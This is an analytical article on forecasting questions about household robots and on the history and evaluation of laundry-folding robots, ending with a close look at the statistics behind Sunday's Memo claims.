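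The challenge became a set of questions on Metaculus, a site that combines people's probability estimates into a community forecast. Barnett wrote the cooking question, keeping Marcus's phrase and setting a deadline of 2030. In October 2024, the community forecast for that question was 27%, from 296 forecasters. The forecast was 88% for an AI that reliably writes more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and 83% for one that converts mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The forecast that more than two of the five achievements would happen before 2030 was 96%.

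The forecasters expected Marcus to lose because they thought AI would probably reach three of his milestones other than cooking. This fits Moravec's paradox quite well. If AI does reach three milestones, that therefore shouldn't count as evidence about robots unless cooking is one of them.

The 27% is also far below the 80% chance that Manifold's traders gave six months later to a robot passing the coffee test before 2030. Most of that gap is probably reasonable, because a cook has to chop, judge when the onions are done, keep raw chicken away from the salad and watch two pans at once. "Competent" is also a standard for somebody doing a job, so one good dish, such as the Tau Robotics humanoid's burger, isn't enough.

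The word "arbitrary" is harder to settle. No number of test kitchens can prove that a robot could cook in any kitchen, so somebody has to choose a number that is good enough. If a robot cooked acceptable meals in 59 randomly chosen kitchens without a failure, we could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below 5%. Even a competent human cook might not pass such a test, and few companies would pay for it, so whoever settles a question like this will have to judge from a few kitchens that the company picked.

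The forecast also predates the espresso runs, Sunday's tests in Airbnb homes and π0.7, so it is better evidence of what forecasters expected in 2024 than of how likely a robot cook is now.

### The model car and the definition of general AI

Metaculus also has a long-running question about when somebody will announce the first general AI system, and its criteria include a robot test. The system must autonomously assemble a 1:8 scale model of a 1979 Formula One car, the Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent model, given suitable hardware and instructions written for people. The criteria accept a single demonstration.

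Building a detailed model car is nearly the reverse of the coffee test. The kit has many small parts that fit together in only one way, so the robot needs great dexterity and has to follow long instructions. But it doesn't need to find anything in a stranger's cupboard, and the kit is the same wherever the robot builds it. A company could have the robot practice for months at one well-lit table. A robot that can do one of these tasks might therefore be unable to do the other.

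The question guards against narrow systems better than the coffee test does, because the same system must also pass a two-hour Turing test and score highly on a wide-ranging exam and on programming problems. The criteria rule out specialized programs that have simply been combined into one system. For example, the system should be able to report on its progress while it builds the model car. Because the car is only one of several tests, the question partly answers Russell Wallace's objection that one task can't measure general intelligence. But the car could also delay the question's resolution, since the question would stay open if an AI passed all the written tests and no robot could build the car.

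The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI excludes robotics. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if that happens, expected it in 2050. The same panel's median date for the three-home coffee test was 16 years earlier. The two dates come from different kinds of question, so the gap is only a rough guide, but the experts evidently do not think a robot needs AGI to make coffee in a stranger's home.

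### Laundry at the speed of a shop worker

Forecasts about laundry go back further. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine learning researchers when machines would fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee", and published the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The median forecast was a 50% chance within 5.6 years, or by around the start of 2022, which has already passed.

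No robot was folding at that standard by then. Rivière and Denain's estimate of robot speeds suggests that slowness was still a problem in 2026. The researchers were too optimistic about this milestone, but one miss doesn't prove that they were badly calibrated, because events given a 50% chance should fail to happen half the time. Grace and colleagues were still using the milestone in their surveys of 2022 and 2023.

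The wording "as fast as" a named kind of worker gives testers something to measure, which most laundry announcements don't. But someone in a clothes shop mostly folds clean, new garments of a few types at a clear counter, and does it all day. A robot could match that worker on a pile of identical sweaters and still be unable to deal with a household basket containing a fitted sheet and a sock inside a trouser leg. A shop worker is also probably faster than most people are at home, so a robot could fail the test and still be useful to a family.

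The milestone is also difficult to settle because Grace and colleagues asked when it would be feasible. They defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose to, build a system for it in less than a year. A task can therefore count as feasible before anyone builds the robot, whereas Manifold doesn't count an ability until somebody documents it. The survey's definition is closer to what people want to know about progress, but a forecaster who missed the date could still argue that a laboratory could have done it and wasn't interested. That argument is weak for laundry, since well-funded companies have since worked hard on folding and their robots are still slow.

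### One borderline success under each set of rules

Suppose a company rents a house that does not appear in its robot's training data. The robot comes in through the front door, finds the kitchen, puts a pod in the machine and makes a decent cup of coffee in 18 minutes. Partway through, the mug catches on its hook, and an operator in another building takes over the arm for 20 seconds to free it. The company publishes a video with a technical report that mentions the correction. It reports no other attempts. A technology magazine covers the demonstration.

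The table shows how this event would be judged under each set of rules, and how it would be judged if the mug had come off the hook without help. The model-car and laundry rules are about other tasks, so only their standards of proof are applied to coffee here.

| Rules | With the remote correction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Popular coffee test | No, the robot had help | Yes |
| Hall's original version | No, the operator gave physical help | No, the robot did not deal with a householder or serve the coffee in another room |
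| Manifold's criteria | Disputed, since "autonomously" applies only to getting around | Probably yes |
| Expert panel's test | No, one home and arguably a mistake | No, one home |
| Competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen | No, one drink in one kitchen | No, one drink in one kitchen |
| Model-car standard: one autonomous demonstration | No, not autonomous | Yes |
| Laundry standard: as well and as fast as a typical worker | No, far too slow | No, far too slow |

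The Manifold result would depend on the person settling it, because the written criteria allow either answer. A strict settler could refuse to resolve it YES because the robot did not show that it could adjust to different equipment, or because the coffee test is meant for robots acting alone. A lenient one could decide that the cup of coffee, the report, the magazine article and the time under 20 minutes met the conditions, and resolve it YES.

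The robot's ability is almost the same in both columns, since a robot that needs 20 seconds of help with a hook is not much worse than one that got lucky with it. If the company had not disclosed that help, the answer under three of the seven sets of rules would likely have been yes, instead of no or disputed.

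## Laundry folding from single towels to mixed garments

Forecasters define success before a robot attempts a task, but the companies and laboratories that announce laundry-folding robots rarely do, so "folding laundry" covers tasks of very different difficulty. In 2010 it meant folding one towel in about 20 minutes. By 2026 it could mean folding white towels for 18 hours in an industrial laundry, or folding clothes in a home the robot had never been in. Robots improved a great deal in between, but not all in the same way. Some later robots fold much faster and work for much longer than their predecessors did, although they handle a narrower range of items.

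### Why cloth is hard

A robot can describe exactly where a mug is with six numbers, three for its position and three for the way it is turned, because the mug's shape is fixed. A towel changes shape, so the robot needs many more. Representing the towel as a grid of 20 by 20 points takes 1,200 numbers, three for each point, and the grid is still too coarse to show a small wrinkle. The points can't move independently, because the threads between them barely stretch, but the towel can still take far more shapes than anyone could list.

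The robot also can't see most of the cloth. A crumpled shirt hides its own sleeves and hem, and a heap is worse because the items hide each other. *Robots Are Really Bad At Folding Towels* (Henn, 2015) describes how hard it is for a robot to tell where the underwear stops and the towel begins.

Cloth rarely starts in the same state twice, and it changes again as soon as the robot touches it. David Held, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Knowable Magazine that the challenge is the number of ways fabric can crumple, multiplied by the number of kinds of clothing, rather than the fabric itself. Many robots move the cloth along a path that the programmer chose beforehand, which often produces a bad fold because the fabric bunches up on the way. A newer algorithm called AdaFold corrects the path at each step.

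Most of this difficulty comes before the first fold. In *Researchers develop a robot that folds towels* (Ness, 2010), the doctoral student Jeremy Maitin-Shepard explained that standard factory techniques can fold a towel once it is in a known position. The unsolved part was getting the towel out of a heap and into a known shape. A demonstration that starts with a shirt flat on a table therefore leaves out most of the problem.

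### The towel robot of 2010

Maitin-Shepard, his supervisor Pieter Abbeel and two undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley, solved that part for towels. They used a prototype of the PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms built by the company Willow Garage, and gave it a heap of towels it had not seen before, in different sizes, colors and materials. The robot worked through each towel in the same order:

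1. It picked a towel out of the heap and held it up, turning it slowly, first with one arm and then with the other.
2. Two high-resolution cameras photographed the fine texture of the cloth. For each pixel in one image, the program looked for the matching spot in an image from another viewpoint. Nearby points shift more between two viewpoints than distant ones do, so the program could work out how far away each spot was and build a 3D map of the hanging towel.
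3. The program searched the map for a corner, and the robot gripped it. The program then repeated the search for a second corner next to the first.
4. Holding two adjacent corners, the robot had the towel by one complete edge, so the rest hung down as a rectangle. It laid the towel on a flat surface, folded it, smoothed it after each fold and added it to a stack.

The choice of adjacent corners matters because a towel hanging from two opposite corners sags into a folded triangle, and its shape would still be unknown. The robot could handle towels it had never seen because the program used only geometric cues, such as the bend of an edge, which are the same on striped and plain towels.

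It folded all 50 towels in 50 trials. By the formula for a run without failures, the true failure rate was probably below 5.8%, a strong result for a robot of any period. But the robot was extremely slow. Matching the pixels in one pair of images took two or three seconds, and the program needed many viewpoints, so finding one corner could take five minutes, according to *Laundry duty getting you down?* (2011), a Berkeley news release. Finding two corners would take about half of the 20 minutes that Henn gives for a towel. If a person needs ten seconds to fold one, the robot took about 120 times as long. Gizmodo's *Watch How Seriously the PR2 Robot Takes Its Laundry-Folding Directive* reports that the video ran at 50 times normal speed, which shortens 20 minutes of work to 24 seconds.

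The method also worked only on rectangles. A search for two adjacent corners is no use on a sock.

### From towels to clothes

By 2011 Abbeel's group had a faster method that worked on clothes too, because it no longer needed a full 3D map. The robot used only how low the article hung from one gripper and its outline when two grippers held it. The program also contained a model of how each type of garment hangs when held at each point.

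The robot started with a list of hypotheses, one for each combination of garment and grip position. It gripped the garment, looked at it, then repeatedly let go of one point, gripped another and looked again. After each look, the program eliminated the hypotheses that did not fit, until one remained, such as a particular type of shirt held at two particular points. With five types of garment and 80 possible grip points on each, for example, there would be 400 hypotheses, and nine looks would be enough if each ruled out half of those remaining.

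The weakness is that someone has to put each type of garment on the list. If the robot picked up something unlisted, it would have no correct hypothesis and could at best settle on a wrong one. Henn reported in 2015 that the Berkeley robot had cut its time for folding a towel to a minute and a half, but that a bundled-up sock or an inside-out onesie could still stump it. He judged that it could not keep up with an average eight-year-old.

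### FoldiMate and Laundroid

While the laboratories worked on unfolding, two companies tried to sell laundry-folding machines for the home. Neither delivered one to ordinary customers.

*Intelligent robots for commercial laundries* (International Federation of Robotics, 2023) explains that industrial laundries have fast folding machines, but that until recently a person had to load every towel or sheet by hand. FoldiMate copied this arrangement for the home. The owner clipped each shirt or towel to the front of the machine, which pulled it in and folded it. This left the owner with the part that had taken the Berkeley robot ten minutes, while the machine did what factory techniques could already handle. The arrangement makes sense in a laundry that processes tons of towels a day, but at home, somebody who has picked up a shirt, found the shoulders and held it straight could fold it in a few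 more seconds. The machine also could not take socks, underwear or large sheets. The company closed in 2021.

Laundroid, a wardrobe-sized cabinet from the Japanese company Seven Dreamers, attempted the hard part of laundry folding, which is starting from loose clothes. The owner dropped them into a drawer at the bottom. Robotic arms inside picked up each item, cameras identified it, and the machine folded and sorted it. Each item took five to ten minutes, so a full load could take hours. At a trade show in 2018, the machine jammed on a reporter's black T-shirt. Staff explained that its cameras could recognize the company's brightly colored demonstration shirts but not black ones. Seven Dreamers filed for bankruptcy in 2019.

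Both companies failed because they ran out of money, and a better-funded company might have lasted longer. But money alone would not have fixed the designs in those years. A machine could be fast if a person straightened the clothes, but it was slow and unreliable if it had to straighten them itself.

### Learning to flatten a shirt

A robot at Berkeley made the flattening much faster in 2022. Avigal, Berscheid and colleagues note in *SpeedFolding* that earlier systems, including the 2010 towel robot, managed only three to six folds an hour. Theirs managed 30 to 40, mostly because it looked at the cloth from above and predicted which movement would make it flatter, without trying to work out the crumpled garment's exact shape.

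The robot had three such movements. In a fling, both arms lifted the shirt, stretched it until their sensors registered enough force, and swung it forward and back so that it spread out as it landed. In a drag, they pulled it across the table so that friction drew out the wrinkles and any sleeve trapped underneath. The third movement fixed small faults, such as a corner lying on top of the shirt, by moving the corner with one arm while the other pressed the cloth down. A neural network chose the movement and the two places to grip. It also estimated whether the shirt was smooth enough to fold. Measuring how much of the table the shirt covered was not enough, because a shirt can cover nearly the right area and still have creases that ruin the fold. The robot then folded the shirt along lines that a person had drawn on a template.

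The network learned from 4,300 actions on a single T-shirt. People labeled the first 600 scenes in an hour. The robot then practiced alone for 16 hours, picking up the shirt and dropping it to create each new starting state. People spent three more hours labeling rarer situations.

It folded that T-shirt in 93% of trials, taking 109 seconds on average when it succeeded. It folded a T-shirt of a different color and stiffness in 80% of trials, with an average time of 141 seconds. It folded a towel in 87% of trials, but only after the team added 20 pictures of smooth towels and retrained the network, which until then could not recognize a flat towel.

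These percentages come from 15 trials each, so 93% means 14 successes and 80% means 12. A difference of two trials is too small to show that the new shirt was harder. Even the better result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 28%. Avigal and colleagues also excluded trials that ended early because the software could not plan a movement. That is reasonable in a study of flattening cloth rather than motion planning, but a robot's owner would count those trials as failures.

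### Mixed garments and foundation models

The systems that attracted the most attention after 2022 drop the separate stages. Physical Intelligence's robot foundation models learn to shake out and straighten clothes from teleoperated demonstrations, so engineers don't write a corner search, a list of garments or a predefined set of flings and drags.

Rivière and Denain describe Physical Intelligence's robots folding a much wider range of items: T-shirts, towels, jeans and shirts that someone has already buttoned. The company's success rate is 95% on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. Its π0.6 model also folded 50 new items, but in only one new home.

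A household cares more about the whole basket of laundry than about any single garment. With a basket of 15 T-shirts and five pairs of jeans, a robot with those success rates would fail on two items on average and would fold everything without a failure only about 11% of the time. Most people would be happy to refold two items, but a forecasting question that required a complete basket would usually resolve No.

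The robots are also slow, especially on the items that make household laundry difficult. Rivière and Denain estimate that Physical Intelligence's robot takes about five times as long as a person to fold towels, at least ten times as long to fold jeans, and about 20 times as long to fold an inside-out T-shirt. A robot's average speed therefore depends heavily on the mix of items in the load.

Programmers struggled with cloth for years, but it is quite forgiving for a robot that learns by imitation. A dropped shirt does not break, a bad fold can be undone and redone, and two arms at a table can do the whole job without much force. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, the roboticist Benjie Holson puts basic laundry folding in a "sweet spot" for current techniques and warns against concluding that robots that can do it can do anything.

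### Napkins and towels by the thousand

Other companies have gone back to folding simple rectangles and worked on endurance. In 2025 the Californian company Dyna Robotics announced that its model DYNA-1 had folded napkins for 24 hours without human help, and called this a "major milestone", according to Kaye's *Robot folds 800 napkins in 24 hours*. Rivière and Denain report that it folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate, at about 60% of human speed.

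A success rate of 99.4% on 850 napkins means about five failures, or about one every five hours. If the attempts were independent, the true failure rate was probably below 1.3%. No earlier folding result supports such a low upper bound, because nobody had reported so many attempts.

The speed is harder to interpret. Folding 850 napkins in 24 hours is one every 102 seconds. If that is 60% of human speed, a person would take about a minute per napkin. That is plausible for an elaborate restaurant fold, but far too long for folding a square into quarters. The comparison may be based on a particular fold, or on a worker's pace over a long shift.

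Since that single run, Dyna has put its robots to work in hotels and laundries for up to 16 hours a day. heise describes them as two permanently installed arms. Over three months they folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial customers, and 99% passed the quality check. Sampling error hardly matters with so many towels, but the 1% that failed is still about 2,000. Dyna has also shown its robot folding in an office lobby, a parking lot and an exhibition hall. A later version folds shirts of different fabrics and sizes at about 40 an hour. Avigal and colleagues' robot reached almost the same rate in 2022 with one T-shirt whose dimensions it knew, so the gain over three years was mainly in the variety of shirts and the length of the run.

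On 3 December, *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) reported the most recent long run. A robot from the French company Gobano Robotics had spent an 18-hour shift on the floor of a French industrial laundry, pulling white towels from a heap and folding them. It succeeded 99.5% of the time and got through 68% as many towels as a human worker would in the same time. Its output over the 18 hours therefore equalled about 12 hours of human work at a steady pace, more than one normal shift.

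The robot, Toutatis, checks its own results and can start again without human help if it misses its grip or the towel lands in an unexpected position (Nikitas, 2026, *Γαλλικό ρομπότ διπλώνει πετσέτες 18 ώρες χωρίς ανθρώπινη βοήθεια*). Gobano's founder, Ziad Khoury, wrote that the robots sometimes fail but eventually succeed. The 99.5% is therefore probably the share of towels folded in the end, and the first-attempt success rate would be lower. This hardly matters for a laundry, because the 68% already reflects the time lost on retries. It would matter more with clothes that a second or third tug could stretch.

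Sixteen years earlier, the Berkeley robot had folded 50 out of 50 towels, and its towels varied more than Gobano's. But it took 20 minutes per towel, which was too slow for a laundry. The description "can fold towels" fits both robots, so it leaves out nearly all of the progress between them.

### The rest of the chore

Folding is one step of doing the laundry. In an article on interest.co.nz, Wai-keung Fung lists others: carrying the basket to the machine, sorting clothes for different programs, taking them out, hanging them up to dry and ironing them. Households also turn clothes the right way out, button shirts, pair socks and put everything away.

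These steps need abilities that folding does not test. To pair socks, a robot has to compare items across the whole heap and remember where it saw the first one. To button a shirt, it has to feel the button pass through a hole that its fingers are covering. A double sheet is wider than most robots can reach. Putting clothes away means moving through the house, opening drawers and knowing who owns what, so fixed arms like Dyna's cannot do it. Holson set separate challenges for socks and dress shirts. Rivière and Denain left buttoning out of their task and still rated basic folding as validated only in the laboratory.

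Several products announced in 2026 do more of the chore. Weave Robotics' stationary Isaac 0 folds a load in 30 to 90 minutes, according to Electronics360's *US company launches laundry-folding home robot with monthly subscription* (2026). If a person would need 15 minutes for the same load, the robot takes two to six times as long. Its successor, Isaac 1, can move around and is designed to sort laundry, make beds and tidy rooms too, according to PYMNTS's *Weave's $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026). A robot called Taku can load washers and fold towels, its makers told ABC News for *Meet Taku* (2026). The home robot Neo also attempts laundry, but DeGeurin notes that a person in a virtual-reality headset controls it.

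A robot that can load a washer and fold a towel may still be unable to take a load of laundry from the basket to the drawer. As of early December 2026, no company appears to have shown a robot doing the whole job with ordinary mixed laundry and no help.

The table shows what "can fold laundry" has meant in each case. Where no one published a comparison with a person, the speeds are based on an assumed human time of ten seconds per item.

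| System | Item | Starting state | Place | Success rate | Time relative to a person | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley towel robot, 2010 | Unseen towels of various sizes | Crumpled, in a heap | Laboratory | 50 of 50 | About 120 times | None |
| FoldiMate, closed 2021 | Shirts, trousers, towels | Held straight by the owner | Prototype for homes | Not published | Not published | A person clips on every item |
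| Laundroid, bankrupt 2019 | Clothes and towels | Loose, in a drawer | Prototype for homes | Not published | About 30 to 60 times | A person loads the drawer |
| SpeedFolding, 2022 | The T-shirt used in training | Crumpled, alone on a table | Laboratory | 93% of 15 trials | About 11 times | None, but some stopped trials left out |
| Physical Intelligence | T-shirts and shorts; jeans | Varied, including inside out; shirts already buttoned | Includes one new home | 95%; 75% on harder items | 5 times for towels, 10 or more for jeans | Not stated |
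| Dyna's 24-hour run, 2025 | Napkins | Not stated | Not stated | 99.4% of over 850 | About 1.7 times | None |
| Gobano's 18-hour shift, 2026 | White towels | In a heap | One industrial laundry | 99.5% | About 1.5 times | None |

Every success rate above 95% in the table is for folding flat, rectangular items, and the only two robots near human speed fold one kind of item all day. The hardest task is folding varied clothing in unfamiliar homes with very few failures. The robotics company Sunday reported in July 2026 that its robot had reached a 99.1% success rate on laundry folding in unseen environments.

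## Sunday's Memo and laundry folding in unfamiliar homes

Sunday's home robot, Memo, completed 778 of 785 attempts to fold a garment, a success rate of 99.1%. Companies that show robots folding laundry often publish little besides a video. Sunday also published what Memo had to fold, where the clothes started, how much preparation each home needed and how people graded the folds. In autumn 2026 it put Memo in 20 households. No other laundry claim of 2026 came with as much detail, but almost all of the evidence comes from Sunday.

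Memo has two arms on a wheeled base, and its spine extends, so it can pick clothes up from the floor or reach as high as seven feet. It is controlled by ACT-2, the successor to the model that operated an espresso machine in 2025.

### What Sunday means by a "Solve"

Sunday announced in March 2026 that it was giving up demonstrations, which it called constrained and designed to impress on a screen (Sunday, 2026). Its chief executive, Tony Zhao, later complained that viewers of a demonstration don't know how many times the robot tried or under what conditions, and that it is hard to tell whether the field is making progress because every company uses its own robot, rooms and objects (IT之家, *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%*, 2026).

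Sunday's alternative is a standard it calls a "Solve", which *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) defines as reliable performance across a declared scope, at a stated adaptation cost. Performance includes the success rate, the quality of the work and the speed. The adaptation cost is whatever extra each new home requires. Sunday says it declared the scope and adaptation cost, and fixed the grading rules, before evaluating its first Solve.

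The order matters because a company that has seen its results can choose a flattering scope. Suppose a robot folds 95% of T-shirts and 75% of jeans, roughly the rates Physical Intelligence reported. It would average 85% on an equal mix. If its developers decided after the test to count only T-shirts, they could report 95% from the same results.

Declaring the scope in advance lets readers see how narrow a claim is, but doesn't require the claim to be broad. A company could declare a Solve for one shirt on one table, and the standard sets no minimum success rate for "reliable".

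Sunday's scope is fairly wide, covering T-shirts, polos, blouses, sleeveless tops, thick and thin long-sleeved tops, pants, leggings and shorts, in sizes from XXS to 8XL. The clothes start crumpled in a basket, in a pile or on the ground. Memo folds them on a bed, from either side or from the foot, in rooms with different lighting. Sunday says Memo used the same model and settings in every home, with no demonstrations there and no further training.

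Sunday excludes socks, bras, underwear and accessories, on the grounds that people pair, sort or hang these instead of folding them. This is convincing for bras but less so for socks, since Sunday's website lists folding piles of socks among the skills Memo learned in October 2025. The results also have no category for towels or sheets, although one of Sunday's videos shows Memo with a large towel. In another video Memo deals with inside-out pants, but Sunday lists this among the skills it has not yet tested as a Solve, along with vacuuming, fastening zippers and making coffee. The 99.1% therefore covers mostly everyday outer clothing, and a real laundry basket would contain a good deal else.

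Sunday consistently calls the evaluation homes unseen. It states that no data from them, or from the clothes in them, went into task-specific training or into choosing the model, but this leaves out pre-training, for which Sunday collects recordings of people doing chores. According to humanoid.guide's *Sunday declares laundry “solved”* (2026), the company has sent data-collection gloves to more than 2,000 paid contributors working across some 500 homes. An overlap with the evaluation homes seems unlikely, but Sunday does not explicitly rule it out.

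### The July evaluation

To succeed, Memo had to fold the garment and put it on a stack without human help. It could retry as often as it needed, so 99.1% is not its first-attempt success rate. The seven failures were three T-shirts, two pairs of leggings, one pair of pants and one blouse. Six of them started in a pile on the bed.

If the attempts were independent, the true failure rate was probably below about 1.7%. The figures for single types of garment are much less certain. Memo folded all seven sleeveless tops and 18 of 19 blouses, results compatible with failure rates of up to 35% and about 23%, respectively. Sunday suspects that blouses are harder because their light fabric gives the robot few stable features to grip and align, but one failure is too little evidence that they are harder.

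Sunday did not publish the number of homes, which is a bigger source of uncertainty. Folds in the same bedroom share a bed, lighting and one family's clothes, so they are not independent evidence about other bedrooms. If the 785 attempts came from ten homes and Memo had no serious trouble in any of them, it could still have serious trouble in up to 26% of similar homes.

One annotator graded each attempt, a second independently reviewed the grade, and a review lead settled any differences. The annotators had practiced on reference folds, and Sunday did not change the rules once grading began. This process is a clear improvement on that of Kress-Gazit's three colleagues, who disagreed about whether a robot had poured ice properly. But Sunday did not report how often its annotators disagreed, and someone who reviews an existing grade may be inclined to accept it.

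The annotators also scored the quality of each completed fold. A fold started with five stars and lost one for each of these kinds of flaw:

- More than two inches of excess material folded inward.
- Edges that should meet but are more than two inches apart.
- A sleeve, leg or hood that sticks out more than two inches.
- A garment that overhangs the stack by more than a third of its width, or a fold that comes undone during stacking.

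Sunday set the limit at two inches because larger errors make noticeable bumps and an unstable stack. Most people would probably accept an error within that limit on a T-shirt going into a drawer, though a clothes shop might not. The average rating was 4.72 stars, and no completed fold received fewer than three.

Because the quality scores are separate from the success rate, readers can apply a stricter standard. The table does this for all 785 attempts. Its last column estimates how often a load of 15 garments would contain no failures, assuming failures are independent. At the published success rate of 99.1%, this is 0.991¹⁵, or about 87%.

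| What counts as a success | Successes out of 785 | Success rate | Estimated loads of 15 with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folded and stacked | 778 | 99.1% | 87% |
| Folded and stacked, with four or five stars | 765 | 97.5% | 68% |
| Folded and stacked, with five stars | 574 | 73.1% | 1% |

The first row is the fairest summary for most households, since a shirt with a four-star fold is still folded. Even by that measure, about one load in eight would contain at least one failure. This estimate assumes that failures are independent, but they probably cluster in difficult homes, perhaps those with dark sheets and a lot of blouses. Most families would then see fewer failures than the estimate implies, and a few would see many more.

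It is still a large improvement on earlier results with mixed clothes. At Physical Intelligence's reported rates, a mixed basket of 20 garments had about an 11% chance of being folded without a failure. At Memo's 99.1% per garment, the chance is about 83%. The comparison is rough because the two companies used different clothes and standards, but those differences can't easily explain such a large gap.

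Memo was slow, however, taking a median of 2 minutes 13 seconds per garment and a mean of 2 minutes 19 seconds, from starting to retrieve the garment to adding it to the stack. These times include retries but exclude the seven failures. Shorts were quickest, with a median of 1 minute 14 seconds, and thin long-sleeved tops were slowest, at 2 minutes 44 seconds. A load of 15 garments would take about 35 minutes.

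If a person needs ten seconds per garment, Memo took about 13 times as long. Even if the person needs 20 seconds to find the garment in a pile, fold it and stack it, Memo took nearly seven times as long. According to its website, however, Sunday trains Memo to move at 50% of a person's natural pace for most tasks. That figure presumably describes the speed of Memo's movements, because a person folding T-shirts at half speed would still finish each one in well under a minute.

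Memo's median time to fold a T-shirt was 2 minutes 15 seconds, slower than the 109 seconds the SpeedFolding robot of 2022 took to fold the one T-shirt it had trained on. The progress in those four years was in how many different clothes and rooms a robot could handle and how rarely it failed.

### Why training at Sunday's offices carried over to homes

A robot trained in a laboratory often performs less well elsewhere. To measure this effect, Sunday trained several versions of its model on different amounts of pre-training data, mostly recordings from sensor gloves that people wore while doing chores. It then gave every version the same final training on a small amount of data from its own premises.

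Sunday tested each version in the settings the final training had covered, and then with new surroundings, objects and starting positions. The table shows how many garments each version folded in 50 attempts.

| Share of the pre-training data | Folded in familiar settings | Folded in unfamiliar settings | Gap between the success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 of 50 | 7 of 50 | 82 points |
| 12% | 50 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 10 points |
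| 25% | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 8 points |
| 50% | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 4 points |
| All | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 0 points |

The column for familiar settings shows why a video from a company's own laboratory is weak evidence of how well a robot will fold laundry elsewhere. In these familiar settings, the version with no pre-training folded 48 of 50 garments and the full version folded all 50, so someone watching both would hardly have noticed a difference. In unfamiliar settings, the version with no pre-training folded only seven.

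Most of the improvement came from the first 12% of the data, which cut the gap from 82 points to 10. The later changes are too small to say much about, as the versions with 12% and 25% of the data were only one garment apart. The final gap of zero is also uncertain, because 50 successes in 50 attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8%. The July evaluation, with 785 attempts, is better evidence of how the full model does in unfamiliar homes.

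The choice of data mattered as well as the amount. In another set of tests, Sunday pre-trained one model on an eighth of its data, selected for quality, and another on an eighth sampled evenly. The model trained on the selected data succeeded 75.6% of the time, and the other 43.8%. Both rates are well below the 90% (45 out of 50) that a similar share of data gave in the table. The two sets of tests must have differed in some way, so it is safer to compare results only within each set.

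If a robot does about as well in homes as it does in the office, engineers can find and fix failures in the office and expect the fixes to work in homes, without visiting hundreds of bedrooms to check each change. Sunday says it got from a generally capable model to 99.1% this way, by running the robot repeatedly on its own premises and training it on the cases that went wrong.

Sunday also tested how little extra training a new behavior needs. It trained four copies of the same pre-trained model, each on a single demonstration of a different folding technique. Each copy then used its technique successfully on a garment that had not appeared in this training. One demonstration is very little extra training, but the pre-trained model had already learned a lot about handling clothes. Because all four techniques were variations on folding, the test doesn't show that one demonstration would be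 enough to teach Memo a different task, such as ironing.

### The trial in 20 homes

Sunday had planned since 2025 to lend Memo to families, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it intended to choose 50 households from the applicants. The trial began in autumn 2026. According to Sunday's website, it is ongoing and limited to laundry in homes new to the robot.

周 (2026) gives the most detailed account of the results in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, reporting on 4 December that Memo had worked in 20 homes over several weeks. It handled 1,860 garments in 121 folding missions, about 15 per mission. Sunday gave it no extra training for any of the homes. The robot drove out of its dock, introduced itself and began folding within 20 minutes. None of the robots had a hardware failure.

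The task was harder than in July in one way. Memo had to sort more than 20 types of garment into four piles, while the July evaluation had nine types and no sorting. Families entered their sorting preferences in an app, and ACT-2 took these as part of its input, so nobody had to retrain it.

Memo worked without remote control for 99.8% of its task time, the figure that attracted the most attention. Comparing this with the 99.1% from July doesn't show whether Memo improved, because the two numbers measure different things. The 99.1% is a share of garments, and an attempt counts only if the garment ends up folded. The 99.8% is a share of time, including time Memo spent folding badly, as long as no operator took over. A robot could therefore crumple every tenth shirt and still score 100% on this measure.

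Measuring an operator's help as a share of time also favors slow robots. If an operator has to take over for three minutes in ten hours of work, the share is 0.5%. A robot that worked at half the speed and needed the same help would take about 20 hours to do the same work, and the share would be only 0.25%.

The number of interventions would be more useful to a family, and a minimum can be estimated. At July's mean speed of 2 minutes 19 seconds, 1,860 garments take about 72 hours. Operators controlled the robot for 0.2% of the time, or roughly 9 minutes. 周 reports that the average intervention lasted less than three minutes, so there must have been at least three. If the average was one minute, there were about nine, or one for every 13 missions. The 72 hours cover only folding, so any time Memo spent sorting or moving around would increase both the total and the minutes of help.

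Three to nine interventions in 121 missions would be very few, but the other missions could still have included failures, because an operator might not step in for a single bad fold. If Memo failed as often as it did in July, about 17 of the 1,860 garments would have ended up unfolded or off the stack. An average family, with 93 garments over the trial, would have had about a 57% chance of seeing at least one failure. The number of garments Memo handled doesn't show whether this happened, since it includes both good and bad folds.

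Sunday also updated the robot's software during the trial, an average of once a week, whereas in July it had used one version throughout. Frequent updates make sense in a trial meant to improve the product, but the totals may combine results from several versions, and the last could be noticeably better or worse than the first.

Before the trial, Sunday spent more than 4,400 hours testing Memo on over 2,000 different garments and ran each finished robot for 50 hours, including vibration and impact tests. This preparation makes the lack of hardware failures less surprising. Memo needed no adaptation to each new home only after this work to get it ready for homes in general.

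### What an outside tester would add

Sunday's standard guards well against one way of misleading oneself or others, which is changing the criteria after the results are in. humanoid.guide praised the company for disclosing more than almost anyone else in the industry, but still called the July evaluation "self-graded homework", because Sunday chose the task and the homes and did all the measuring. Outsiders also have to trust that Sunday set the scope and rules in advance, because it published them in the same announcement as the results. It could easily have posted the rules publicly a month before the test.

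The choice of homes is probably the most important thing Sunday controls. The families in the autumn trial had all applied to have a robot, and Sunday picked them from its waiting list. Families that volunteer may have more space around the bed than most, or more patience. Sunday could also have avoided homes with steep stairs or narrow doors for safety reasons. The results are still evidence about homes that Sunday thought suitable, but the share of homes that are suitable is unknown.

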